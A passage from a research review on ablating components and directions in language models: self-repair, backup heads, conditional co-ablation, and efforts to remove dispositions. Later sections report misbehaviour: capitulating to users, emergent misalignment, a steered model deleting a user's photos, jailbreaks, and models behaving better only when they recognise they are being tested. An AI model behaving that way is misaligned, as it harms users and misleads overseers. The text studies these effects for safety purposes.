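Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the dose gradually in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models had to judge whether a statement was true, and one or two neurons in each carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues changed the signal in these core neurons step by step and measured how much each of 81 later components, mostly single neurons, contributed to the right verdict. If λ is the dose, with 1 for the normal signal, 0 for none and −1 for the opposite signal,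 they propose that a component's contribution is

E(λ) = a + gλ,

where a and g are fixed numbers for that component. If g is negative, the component works against the core neurons and contributes more as their signal weakens.

A component with a = 0.5 and g = −0.5 (again invented values) contributes 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 in the intact model, so it seems to do nothing. Without the core signal, it contributes 0.5. It therefore looks exactly like a dormant backup, although its connection to the core neurons has not changed.

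Ahmad and colleagues found that 68 of the 81 components responded reliably to the core signal, and 52 of those worked against it. They fitted a line to each component's response at three doses, then tested it at two doses in between, where the typical error was 9% of the component's range. The lines no longer held at doses beyond −1. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test in the name-completion circuit followed the same pattern, and all seven worked against the name movers.

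Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is too noisy to have a single explanation. Ahmad and colleagues think it has one, and their account could explain some of the noise, because a standard ablation changes the model by a different amount on every prompt, so even a fixed connection produces a varying response. But their evidence from large models comes from one task with a one-word answer. They also chose components whose outputs promote or suppress words related to truth, so the proportion that opposed the core may not be typical.

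Their finding might help a developer look for compensating components before an ablation. The match between the core neurons' output and what a later component reads, calculated from the weights alone, predicted fairly well how strongly that component would respond. But it predicted the component's ordinary effect on the verdict about equally well, so it does not single out the components that compensate.

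### Why models repair themselves

Self-repair is puzzling because nobody ablates a model's heads during normal training or use, so withstanding ablation seems to bring no benefit. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training may occasionally break a component, which would favour networks that still work without it. They call this "natural dropout" and have not tested the conjecture.

Much of the evidence suggests instead that self-repair is a side effect of mechanisms with other uses. The rescaling is plainly such a mechanism, and copy suppression probably is too, because it improves ordinary predictions by stopping the model from repeating words too confidently. Both would produce self-repair even if withstanding damage had never helped the model.

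*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general mechanism of this sort. The researchers compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the average between neighbours was about −0.2, so on average, each layer partly undid what the one before it had added. In OLMo 7B, the pattern was absent after 5% of training and had begun to appear by 21%.

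When Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed too. Ablating a layer should therefore remove some of the correction as well, which would look like self-repair. This can't be the whole explanation of self-repair, because it also occurs in GPT-2, which lacks this pattern.

Rushing and Nanda discuss the broader iterative inference hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the residual stream holds an evolving estimate of the answer, and many layers do similar work, each reducing the remaining error. If one head failed to move a name, the signal that a name needs moving would stay in the residual stream, and a later head would respond to it.

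Two of their experiments support this. When they gave the backup name movers the input that the name movers normally receive, the backups started to move names, so they already had the ability. They also multiplied a head's output by three and added it to the head's own input. This reduced the direct effect of some heads, which makes sense if the output also signals that the job is done.

*Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) reports some evidence of self-repair in transformers that make predictions from tables of data rather than text. Later layers made up for a skipped middle or late layer, but not for a skipped early one. A small model that ran a single layer repeatedly also performed about as well as one with six different layers, which would be expected if the layers do similar work.

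The hypothesis doesn't fit every component. Rushing and Nanda saw little sign of self-repair for heads that attend to the previous token, or for induction heads, which continue a pattern that occurred earlier in the text. These observations were informal, but a plausible explanation is that when one head needs another's output, a replacement that acts too late is useless. Such components would be better targets for removal than the name movers if the unwanted behaviour depends on them and little else does.

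Gupta and colleagues found a possibly relevant difference between small and large Pythia models when they measured the logit difference after each layer. In the four smaller models, it rose above its final value and then fell back, while in the two largest it was highest at the end. They suggest that small models overshoot and then correct themselves, so an ablation releases a correction that larger models hardly need. Suppression and overshoot broadly rose and fell together during training, but nobody has yet changed one to see whether the other changes too.

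### A frozen network and an injured brain

Hong's mice recovered with practice after losing part of their cortex, and Otchy's finches recovered their song over several days. A language model with fixed weights cannot recover through practice or time, because running it does not change it. Any mechanism that compensates for the ablation must therefore have been in the model beforehand.

Backup heads are therefore closest to degeneracy, because they normally behave differently from the name movers but can produce the same output. Sajid's simulated patients similarly switched to an alternative system for repeating words without relearning any connections. But they switched only after a run of wrong answers, whereas GPT-2's backup heads respond before the model produces a word.

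Copy suppression has more in common with diaschisis, because the negative heads are intact but become less active when they lose their usual input. Such a change adds to a stroke patient's deficit, but it reduces the deficit in GPT-2 because the negative heads had been suppressing the answer. Sprague's cats similarly began turning towards objects again after a second operation removed inhibition from the other side of the brain.

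In the part of self-repair due to LayerNorm, the model only divides the remaining activations by a smaller number. No component takes over any of the ablated component's function, so this is neither degeneracy nor recovery.

A neurologist has to retest a patient months later because the remaining brain tissue changes. A model doesn't change while its weights stay fixed, so a developer learns nothing by waiting and repeating the same prompts. New prompts are still informative, because the later components can respond differently to each one.

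## Ablating several components at once to find hidden backups

Wang and colleagues found GPT-2 small's backup heads only after ablating all three name movers together. The third premise of the removal argument is that nothing else in the model can produce the behaviour once a part is gone. Establishing this premise requires ablating several components at once, because ablating only one leaves all its alternatives in place.

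### Components joined by OR

If two parallel circuits can each produce a behaviour, both will seem unnecessary unless someone ablates them together. Price and Friston made a similar argument about brains.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls this an OR gate and distinguishes it from an AND gate, which works only if both inputs are present, and an ADDER gate, which sums its inputs. The table uses invented numbers to show how much of a behaviour of strength 10 disappears in each case.

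| Arrangement | Ablate A | Ablate B | Sum of the two | Ablate both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| ADDER | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| AND | 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 |

Ablating components one at a time predicts the effect of ablating them together only for the ADDER. To remove a behaviour, a developer has to cut every input to an OR gate but only one input to an AND gate.

Some automated searches for circuits ablate connections one after another and leave each one ablated if the output hardly changes. At an OR gate, where either A or B is enough to produce the output, ablating A first changes nothing, so the search discards it. Ablating B then changes the output because A is already gone, and the search reports only B. If it had started with B, it would have reported only A. A developer who ablates only the reported component in the original model leaves the other one working.

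Experimenters can also run the test in reverse, starting from an input that doesn't trigger the behaviour and pasting in one component's value from an input that does (Heimersheim and Nanda, *How to use and interpret activation patching*, 2024). Single interventions find both A and B at an OR gate, because restoring either one brings the behaviour back, but they miss both at an AND gate, where restoring only one isn't enough.

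Chen and colleagues combined the two kinds of experiment in GPT-2 small on three tasks, including name completion. They compared sets of equal size, from 100 to 5,000 connections, and found that cutting a set chosen with both kinds of experiment harmed performance more than cutting one chosen by ablation alone. In the name-completion task, the OR gates almost always joined components with the same function, as one would expect of backups.

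### Two rocks and one bottle

In 1973 the philosopher David Lewis proposed that an event E causally depends on an event C if E would occur with C and would not occur without it. Ablation experiments apply the same test to the parts of a network. Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that they therefore miss the same causes that Lewis's test misses.

Suppose Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and both rocks hit at the same moment. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so by Lewis's test the breaking depends on neither throw. Philosophers call this overdetermination, where several causes act at once and each is sufficient. If Suzy's rock arrives first, Billy's rock breaks nothing, but it would have broken the bottle if Suzy had missed. This is preemption, where one sufficient cause acts and another would have acted in its absence.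 Mueller classifies backup heads as a case of preemption.

Preemption is easier to find than overdetermination, because a researcher who knows the active component can ablate it and look for others that now matter. With overdetermination, there is no obvious place to start. Mueller also writes that ordinary ablation would reveal the active cause and miss only the waiting one. That is true only if the backup makes up for just part of the loss. A perfect backup would leave the output unchanged, so ablation would miss both. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by using direct effects, which exclude the response of later heads, to find name movers.

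In 2024 Mueller knew of no confirmed case of overdetermination in a large language model. When several components have the same effect, their contributions usually add up, so ablating any one of them makes a measurable difference. But it is easy to imagine a milder form of overdetermination, in which either of two neurons can push a third almost to its maximum, so ablating only one of them has little effect.

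The reverse experiment works less well for preemption, because the experimenter pastes in the value that the backup had while the primary component was still working. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GPT-2 small. Ablating one backup head lowered the logit difference by 0.05 in the otherwise intact model, and by 0.31 when the name movers were also ablated. Pasting the head's normal output into a run on a sentence with other names raised the difference by only about 0.12.

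Three other heads on Wang and colleagues' list of backups already contribute in the intact model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that each had about the same effect with and without the name movers. Wang and colleagues had listed eight heads that belonged to no other group and had an effect above 2% after the ablation, a choice they describe as arbitrary.

### The completeness test

Wang and colleagues devised a test of whether their circuit of 26 heads included everything the model uses for the task. Let F(M) be the average logit difference of the full model M, and F(C) that of the circuit C running alone, with every head outside it ablated. The circuit is complete if, for every set K of its heads,

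|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

is small. In other words, the same damage should affect the circuit and the model equally.

Suppose a model has two circuits that can each do a task alone, and a researcher has found only the first. By itself, that circuit matches the whole model's logit difference of, say, 3.5. Now let K, the set of ablated components, be the entire first circuit. Nothing remains of the researcher's circuit, so its logit difference is 0, but the model still reaches 3.5 through the second circuit. The gap of 3.5 shows that the researcher has missed something.

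A circuit of 26 heads has 2²⁶ subsets, or about 67 million, so Wang and colleagues tried only a sample. The gaps were small for ten random sets and for the circuit's own groups of heads, such as the name movers. They then built ten more sets one head at a time, trying to make the gap as large as possible. The largest gap was 3.09, or 87% of the intact model's logit difference of 3.56. A developer who used the circuit to predict the result of ablating one of those sets could be wrong by nearly the full size of the behaviour.

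The sets with the largest gaps mixed heads from several groups, and Wang and colleagues could not interpret most of these sets. They also tested a smaller circuit without the backups or the negative heads. When run alone, it came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, while the 26-head circuit fell short by 0.46. But the smaller circuit failed even the tests with random sets, so a circuit can perform the task very well in isolation and still leave out the backups.

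### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues avoid searching through all possible sets by starting from a set S of components that the analyst already knows, such as the three name movers. In their method, conditional co-ablation, they ablate every other component u twice, once in the intact model and once with S already ablated. The score is the growth in the effect:

score(u) = E(u, with S ablated) − E(u, in the intact model).

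E measures how much ablating u changes the logits. If vᵢ is the change in the logit of token i, and pᵢ is the probability that the intact model gives that token, then

E = Σ pᵢ (vᵢ − v̄)², where v̄ = Σ pᵢ vᵢ,

averaged over the prompts. Subtracting v̄ removes any change common to all the logits, which would leave the model's probabilities as they were. A component that matters equally in both conditions scores zero, however important it is.

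Gong and colleagues prove that measuring components one by one in the intact model can fail to distinguish a backup from an irrelevant part. A simplified version of their proof uses a model in which the right name's lead over the wrong one is

lead = 2 × [q + (1 − q) × b].

Here q is 1 if the primary component is present and 0 if it is ablated, and b is the activity of a backup, normally 1. Another component, n, is also normally 1 but does not affect the lead.

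| Ablated | Lead |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 |
| Backup b | 2 |
| Irrelevant n | 2 |
| Primary | 2 |
| Primary and b | 0 |
| Primary and n | 2 |

In the intact model, q is 1, so the term containing b vanishes. Components b and n have the same activity, and neither ablating them nor changing them slightly affects the lead, so neither ablation nor gradient-based methods can distinguish them. Once the primary component is gone, ablating b lowers the lead from 2 to 0, while ablating n still does nothing. If the model chooses between only two names, a lead of 2 gives the correct name a probability of 0.88. The score of b is then 0.88 × 0.12 × 2², or about 0.42, and the score of n is 0.

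The interaction between two components is the effect of ablating both minus the effects of ablating each alone. In the example, it is 2 − 0 − 0 = 2 for the primary component and b, and 0 for the primary component and n. The interaction of a larger group is what remains of its joint effect after subtracting the single effects and interactions of the smaller groups within it. The effect of a joint ablation is therefore the sum of all the single effects and interactions. For eleven heads, that sum has 2,047 terms, and single ablations measure only eleven of them.

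If S has three heads, a candidate u has seven interactions with them: three with individual heads, three with pairs and one with all three together. Gong and colleagues prove that ablating S changes u's effect by the sum of all seven, so they don't have to measure each one. But interactions in opposite directions can cancel, so a component that interacts strongly with S may score close to zero.

### What remained after eleven ablations

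Gong and colleagues' results for the name-completion task show that the effects of ablating components one at a time can poorly predict the effect of ablating them together. The table shows how much the logit difference fell from its starting value of 2.57.

| Ablated heads | Sum of single effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

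Even with all eleven heads ablated, about half of the logit difference remained, and the model still gave the right name the higher logit on 71% of prompts. Other parts of the model clearly also contribute to the answer.

The fall of 0.28 is proportionally larger than the 5% fall (about 0.18) that Wang and colleagues measured for the same three name movers, but the experiments used different prompts and replacement values. Wang and colleagues used 15 sentence templates and replaced each head's output with an average, while Gong and colleagues used one template and set the outputs to zero. Nobody has measured how much each of these differences contributes to the gap between the results.

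Gong and colleagues tested whether their score would have identified the backups by supplying the three name movers as S and ranking the other 141 heads. They summarised each ranking as the probability that a randomly chosen backup from Wang and colleagues' list ranks above a randomly chosen head that isn't on it, which would be 0.5 for guessing. Conditional co-ablation reached 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best standard method of estimating each head's importance in the intact model.

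As a control, they searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in how much harm ablating them did. With these sets as S, the result averaged only 0.40. The result therefore depends on which heads are removed, not just on the amount of damage.

However, only four of the eight listed backups were among the eight highest-ranked heads, so a developer who ablated the top eight would have missed the other four. The intact model also contains more information than the 0.665 suggests. Gong and colleagues could rank heads almost as well (0.93) by how closely the size of their output rose and fell with that of the name movers. Their proof doesn't rule this out, because it covers only measurements of single components, and this measurement compares components with each other.

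The top eight heads did account for much of the repair, whether or not they were on the list. When Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers and held these eight at their normal output, so that they could not respond, the logit difference fell by a further 0.90. Holding the eight listed backups fixed instead lowered it by only 0.57.

They also ran the completeness test, but on only one set K, the three name movers. With no backups in the circuit, the gap between its response and the model's was 0.47. Adding the top eight heads reduced the gap to 0.24, while adding eight random heads gave a gap of 0.50. This test is much easier than the one that produced the gap of 3.09, which was the largest that Wang and colleagues found among many sets. A cruder ranking, which used only each head's effect after S is ablated, reduced the gap further, to 0.18, although it was much worse at finding the listed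 backups.

Finding the backups and removing the ability turned out to be different goals. When Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers together with the top eight heads from their own method, the model still preferred the right name on 78% of prompts. Ablating the name movers with the eight heads chosen by the best standard method reduced this to 18%, even though none of those eight was a listed backup. This second ablation also changed the model's predictions on unrelated text more than three times as much as the first.

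A developer may do better to look for a component that the primary route and its backups both need. Wang and colleagues list four S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small, which send the name movers a signal about which name to avoid. Ablating these heads alone lowered the logit difference by 1.31, about as much as ablating all eleven name movers and backups. This is probably because the name movers and backups can substitute for each other, but both depend on the same earlier signal. A developer would still have to check what else the S-inhibition heads do.

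Ablating more heads doesn't always lower the logit difference further. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of the 26 circuit heads with outputs from a prompt about other people, the logit difference fell by 4.75, but when they did this to all 144 heads, it fell by only 3.68. The other 118 heads help the model choose the right name when the circuit is intact, but push it towards the wrong one when the circuit is ablated. A fall of 3.68 is close to the whole logit difference that Wang and colleagues measured in the intact model, so ablating every head probably leaves the model with no preference, while ablating only the circuit leaves it preferring the wrong name. Ranking the two ablations by the size of the fall would therefore wrongly suggest that ablating only the circuit comes closer to removing the preference.

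### The size of the search

Conditional co-ablation works only if the analyst already knows the primary components. Researchers knew GPT-2 small's name movers from months of earlier work on one simple task, and few behaviours that a developer wants to remove have been studied that much.

Without a known starting set, one could try every combination of heads. Gong and colleagues report about 0.02 seconds per test for GPT-2 small on one GPU. At that speed, testing all 10,296 pairs of heads would take less than four minutes, and all 487,344 sets of three less than three hours, but the roughly 9 × 10¹⁵ sets of eleven would take nearly six million years. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 heads, even the sets of three would take about a year. A search that stops at three can also fail completely, because if four routes can each produce the behaviour on their own, ablating any three leaves it unchanged.

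Mueller suggests greedy search as a compromise but warns against assuming that the causes it misses are few and random. Some kinds of behaviour may have more backups than others, in which case researchers would consistently overlook the components behind those behaviours.

It is also unclear how far the method's advantage extends beyond GPT-2 small. Gong and colleagues tested eight other models with up to 8 billion parameters, in which nobody has identified the backups. In each model, they ablated four induction heads and ten other heads. In all eight, the ten heads chosen by their method harmed the model's ability to continue repeated sequences more than ten random heads did. But on average across model families, ten heads chosen by applying a standard method to the intact model did about as much harm (6.9 times the random figure, compared with 6.7 times for Gong and colleagues' method).

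If a behaviour survives the first joint ablation, a developer can add the newly found backups to S and repeat the procedure until the behaviour disappears or the harm to other abilities becomes too great. Each round can reveal only components that matter on the prompts tested. In the earlier example of the model that agrees with its users, more rounds on prompts beginning "I think" would never expose head B, which responds only when a user mentions a profession.

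## Removing dispositions by ablating a few connections or directions

In a 2023 experiment on toxic language, Li and colleagues used an automatic search to choose which of GPT-2 small's 11,611 connections to cut. The search used only examples of toxic and ordinary text, so they did not need to know in advance which components were responsible.

### Twelve connections in GPT-2 small

The toxic examples were comments from 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board that a Google classifier had scored above 0.9 for toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1. The ordinary examples were 10,000 samples of web text. Li and colleagues gave every connection a number w between 0 and 1. If the connection runs from component A to component B, then B receives

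w × (A's output) + (1 − w) × (replacement value),

so the connection is intact at w = 1 and cut at w = 0. All these numbers start at 1, and the search adjusts them together in small steps to make this sum as small as possible:

loss on ordinary text − 0.2 × loss on toxic text + penalty for cuts.

Because of the minus sign, the sum shrinks as the model gets worse at predicting toxic text. The penalty grows over time, so the search can first find cuts that work and then restore the connections that didn't need cutting. At the end, Li and colleagues rounded each w to 0 or 1. With zero as the replacement value, 12 connections stayed cut. A second search used average values instead and cut 84.

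They preferred this to ordinary fine-tuning partly because a model with over 100 million adjustable weights can learn to do badly on only the toxic examples it sees. A search that adjusts 11,611 numbers has less capacity to memorise those examples. It can also cut several routes at once, but it may still miss connections joined by OR, because turning one of them down slightly changes nothing, so the search may never start removing them.

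Li and colleagues then had the model continue toxic prompts and scored its continuations with another classifier. In the table, the "worst prompts" are those for which the original model's continuation scored above 0.9.

| Model | Toxicity, all prompts | Toxicity, worst prompts | Loss on toxic text | Loss on ordinary text | Loss on ordinary text that follows toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
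| Original | 0.453 | 0.944 | 4.954 | 4.264 | 4.617 |
| 12 connections cut | 0.328 | 0.567 | 5.027 | 4.280 | 4.623 |
| 84 connections cut | 0.280 | 0.441 | 4.895 | 4.180 | 4.515 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.009 | 0.008 | 11.817 | 4.240 | 7.402 |

The 12 cuts lowered average toxicity by 28%, and by 40% on the worst prompts, with almost no effect on ordinary text. Some of the improvement on the worst prompts may be luck. Li and colleagues picked those prompts because the original model's responses to them were especially toxic, and if the responses were generated partly at random, a second set would probably be a little less toxic even without any cuts.

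By Li and colleagues' own definition, the cuts did not remove the behaviour, because removal requires a high loss on toxic text that the model used to predict well. On toxic texts where the original loss was below 5, the average loss rose only from 4.435 to 4.486, so the model gave each correct token about 5% less probability. The cuts would meet the definition only if the threshold for a high loss lay between those two numbers. The model with 84 cuts wrote less toxic text than the original but predicted it slightly better. The cuts therefore weakened the disposition to write toxic text but left the model able to predict it about as well as before.

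Fine-tuning towards the same goal nearly eliminated toxic continuations and made the model very bad at predicting toxic text. It did no harm when the model saw only ordinary text, but when ordinary text followed something toxic, the fine-tuned model gave each correct token only about a sixteenth of the probability that the original did. A chatbot with this problem might become incoherent whenever a user was abusive. Fine-tuning was therefore much more effective than the 12 cuts, but less specific.

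### Ablating a direction instead of a part

If many components contribute to the same signal, cutting a few connections removes only some of it. Directional ablation targets the signal itself by removing the part of each residual stream vector that lies along one direction, u. To find u, researchers usually record the model's activations on prompts that produce the behaviour and on similar prompts that don't. They average each set of activations, subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to length 1.

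Suppose the residual stream had only two numbers, and averaged (3, 1) when the behaviour occurs and (0, −3) when it doesn't. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, and dividing by that length gives u = (0.6, 0.8). For a vector h = (5, 5), the reading along u is 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 7. Ablation subtracts 7u and leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose reading is zero. Ablation also sets the reading of any other vector to zero, and leaves the part at right angles to u unchanged.

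Researchers can do this at every layer while the model runs. They can also make it permanent by removing u from the output of every matrix that writes to the residual stream.

Steering, a related technique, adds or subtracts a fixed multiple of u. Subtracting 5u changes a reading of 7 to 2 and a reading of 1 to −4. Ablation sets both to zero, which can be as far outside the normal range for a direction as for a single component.

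Directional ablation can get around self-repair when the backup writes along the ablated direction, even if the developer doesn't know the backup exists. Suppose head A adds 3 along direction u, and head B adds nothing along u unless A is ablated, in which case it adds 2.5. Ablating A still leaves a signal of 2.5, but ablating u at every layer removes the whole signal, however much B adds.

This fails if B writes along a different direction that later components can also use. It also fails if u accompanies the behaviour without causing it, because comparing averages doesn't show whether a difference in activations causes the behaviour. And a direction that many components share may serve many purposes, so ablating it affects all of them.

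Ablating a single direction has often removed a model's disposition to refuse requests, so at least one important disposition can depend heavily on one direction. Other dispositions have been harder to remove.

### Giving in to a user who objects

Language models often abandon a correct answer when a user objects to it. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale*, looked for a direction behind this behaviour in eight Qwen and Llama models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. For each model, they kept the questions it first answered correctly from a pool of 568 trivia questions. They then objected by expressing doubt, citing an expert, showing distress or saying that other people disagreed, with five wordings for each kind of objection. Another language model judged whether the second answer was still right.

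To find the direction, Aamir and Bin Adil compared the model's activations when it gave in with its activations when it held firm on the same question, so that the direction wouldn't just separate hard questions from easy ones. They then tested it on questions they had left out. The score is the probability that a random case of giving in has a higher reading along the direction than a random case of holding firm, so guessing would score 0.5. They had set a pass mark of 0.70 in advance. All three models with 7 billion parameters or more passed, and all five smaller ones failed.

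They ablated the direction at every layer in only three of the eight models, one of which was a control whose direction had failed the test.

| Model | Score of the direction | Gave in before ablation | Change in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B (control) | 0.632 | 24.0% | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | 17.8% | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | 21.2% | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |

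After the ablation, Qwen2.5-7B gave in only about a quarter less often. The share of cases in which it withdrew its answer without giving another also fell slightly, from 2.0% to 1.5%, so it hadn't simply become evasive. The ablation had no clear effect in Llama-3.1-8B.

Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that a direction has to pass the test comfortably before ablating it will change anything. Three models are too few to establish this. The control's confidence interval also includes a fall of 4.8 points, so the rejected direction could have had as large an effect as the accepted one. And because the control used a different model, it doesn't show what ablating a random direction in Qwen2.5-7B would have done. The Llama result is more informative because its interval rules out a fall that large. However, about 13% of that model's answers degenerated into repetition with or without the ablation.

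The direction may also reflect the wording of the objection, because whenever a model gave in once and held firm once on the same question, the two objections were of different kinds. Aamir and Bin Adil fitted a separate direction for each kind and found that the directions were broadly similar, so wording is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on narrow examples of bad behaviour, such as insecure code or harmful medical advice, can make it misbehave on unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It suits ablation experiments because the misbehaviour is frequent and the original model is available for comparison.

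In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) looked for the source of emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf ran the same response through the model twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. Because the response was identical, the difference in activations reflected how the model represented the speaker. Nadaf repeated this in four areas of advice and found that the four areas shared a small set of directions.

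Nadaf then ablated these directions throughout fine-tuning on harmful examples. None of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with 27.7% without ablation and 27.5% when an equal number of random directions were ablated.

Ablating the same directions while the model wrote its answers, after ordinary fine-tuning, removed only 36% of the misalignment (confidence interval 17% to 52%). Ablating random directions again had no clear effect. The directions apparently mattered much more for acquiring the disposition than for expressing it. Similarly, Kawai's rats needed the motor cortex to learn a movement but not to perform it. Nadaf notes that the remaining misalignment could come from other routes, or that the later ablation could be a weaker intervention.

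Three attempts to edit the weights after fine-tuning did worse. Nadaf tested one by adding the directions back in growing amounts until the model misbehaved. A successful removal should have raised the amount needed, but the edited model misbehaved at the same amount as the unedited one. When Nadaf extracted the directions again from the edited model, about 97% of what he found lay in the space that the edit was supposed to have cleared. Other weight edits might still work, because all three attempts relied on the same translation of the directions into weights, which overlapped with the directions behind the misalignment by little more than chance.

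When ablation was used during training to prevent the broad behaviour, the model also gave no bad advice in the area it had been trained on, where its score for following the training examples fell from 0.902 to zero. That loss is harmless in itself, but it suggests that the ablation blocked the narrow behaviour as well as the broad one. A model fine-tuned on harmless examples kept a full score under the same ablation. This is only mildly reassuring, because the score depends on how well-behaved the answers are, and the ablation makes answers better behaved in general.

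Nadaf also describes experiments by Drake and Eberstadt in which ablation and steering had opposite effects. Ablation during fine-tuning reduced misalignment in models of two other sizes, but steering a 7-billion-parameter model away from the bad persona raised misalignment from 24% to 51%. Their explanation is that steering subtracts a fixed amount, which pushes the persona reading below zero, and training then compensates by pushing it back up.

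In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one each on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. In each copy, they ranked the attention heads by how strongly they pushed the model's activations towards a misalignment direction. The same three heads were in the top five in all three copies. They then replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with the outputs of the same heads in the original model.

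| Fine-tuned on | Misaligned answers | With top five heads replaced | With five random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The random heads came from the same layers as the chosen ones, and the figures are averages over ten random sets. The chosen heads clearly matter more, and replacing them didn't make the answers less coherent. But between a quarter and three fifths of the misalignment remained, and the test used only nine prompts, with 16 answers each.

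This isn't yet a practical way to repair a model, because the replacement outputs come from running the original model alongside the fine-tuned one, and a developer who still has the original could go back to using it. Haseeb and Tahir also set the top heads to zero, which needs no second model. That reduced the probability of prewritten misaligned answers relative to aligned ones, but they don't report how often the model gives misaligned answers when it writes freely under this ablation.

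Steering has also given partial results once the disposition has formed. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), steering a misaligned 70-billion-parameter Llama model towards honesty cut misaligned answers from 40.7% to 24.2% with one method and 20.8% with another. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) compares two remedies for a misaligned model that handles images. Further fine-tuning on harmless examples lowered its misalignment score from 70.7 to 40.8, and subtracting a misalignment direction lowered it by less. A little more training may therefore work better than ablation, so developers have good reason to compare the two.

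### Two ablations that changed little

An ablation can fail to change behaviour for reasons other than backups. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) extracted a direction from 25 models by comparing sentences about pain with sentences about fear, misfortune, harmless bodily sensations and other subjects. They then removed it from the weights and gave the models 100 conversations in which a user insulted, manipulated or repeatedly rejected them. 24 of the 25 models answered essentially as they had before the removal.

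This null result shows little, because even the intact models showed hardly any of the relevant behaviour. They mostly agreed with the user or explained that an AI has no feelings. Tagliabue and colleagues acknowledge this limitation themselves.

They also checked whether each ablation had removed the direction. Editing the weights reduced the reading along the direction to zero at every layer. Some ablations applied while the model was running reduced it by only about 40%, so their failure to change the model's behaviour is even weaker evidence.

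The exception was Gemma 2 2B Instruct, which sometimes began to treat hostility as a joke. It did so in 26 of 100 conversations after two versions of the pain direction were removed. It did so in none before the removal, or when a fear, negative-emotion or random direction was removed instead. The ablation therefore gave this model a new response to insults instead of removing an unwanted one.

Adding the direction had much larger effects. Tagliabue and colleagues gave a fine-tuned Qwen model with 32 billion parameters a choice of two buttons, one that deleted a user's treasured photos and one that did nothing. The model chose to delete the photos 75% of the time with the pain direction added, 13% with a random direction and never without steering. It also never deleted them in 560 choices that followed conversations with an abusive user, although such conversations naturally activate the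 direction. A direction can thus produce harmful behaviour when enough of it is added, even if the model's ordinary behaviour doesn't depend on it, so ablating a direction because it steers well could leave that ordinary behaviour unchanged.

Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, tried to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. Four of the 30 jailbreaks they tried on Llama-2-7B-chat worked. For each of these, they used a separate network to break the model's MLP outputs down into features, then set to zero the three features whose activity had increased most compared with a harmless prompt. This did not restore refusal in any of the four cases.

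Wagle and colleagues suggest that other features compensated for the loss, but they don't show the data behind this. The failure has simpler explanations. The three features made up only about 15% of the newly active signal, so removing them left most of it in place. They were also the most active features, which may not be the ones that most influenced the answer, and they came from the model's early layers. The experiment covered only four cases, and a method that works half the time would fail in all four about 6% of the time.

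The failure still rules out an easy fix for these particular jailbreaks. Conditional co-ablation, starting from the features with the largest measured effect, could show whether backups caused the failure.

### What laboratories report

Anthropic's system cards, which describe how the company tested each new model, report interventions on directions, mainly to check other tests. A model may behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested, so Anthropic's researchers suppress the internal signs of this recognition and see whether the model still behaves well.

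Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes tests that use honeypots, which tempt the model to misbehave, and longer conversations with an automated auditor. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, the researchers steered against features related to evaluation and against directions that separate real scenarios from fictional ones. The model then less often mentioned that it was being tested, and sometimes gave more misaligned responses. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* reports that the rate of misaligned responses rose from 0% to 8%.

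The same problem could affect tests of whether an ablation has removed a disposition. A model that stops misbehaving after an ablation may have lost the disposition, or it may be behaving well because it recognises the test. A developer could check by suppressing that recognition in the ablated model too.

Anthropic ran a similar experiment on Claude Mythos Preview. According to hugobowne, in *Evaluation Awareness*, suppressing the signs of recognition made the model more willing to cooperate with misuse but had limited effect on deception and power-seeking. The model was still misaligned less often than two earlier Claude models were without steering. Anthropic also used steering to study what causes misbehaviour. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) quotes the card's conclusion that directions for negative emotions make the model stop and think, but objects that the evidence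 mixes emotions such as paranoia with personality traits such as perfectionism.

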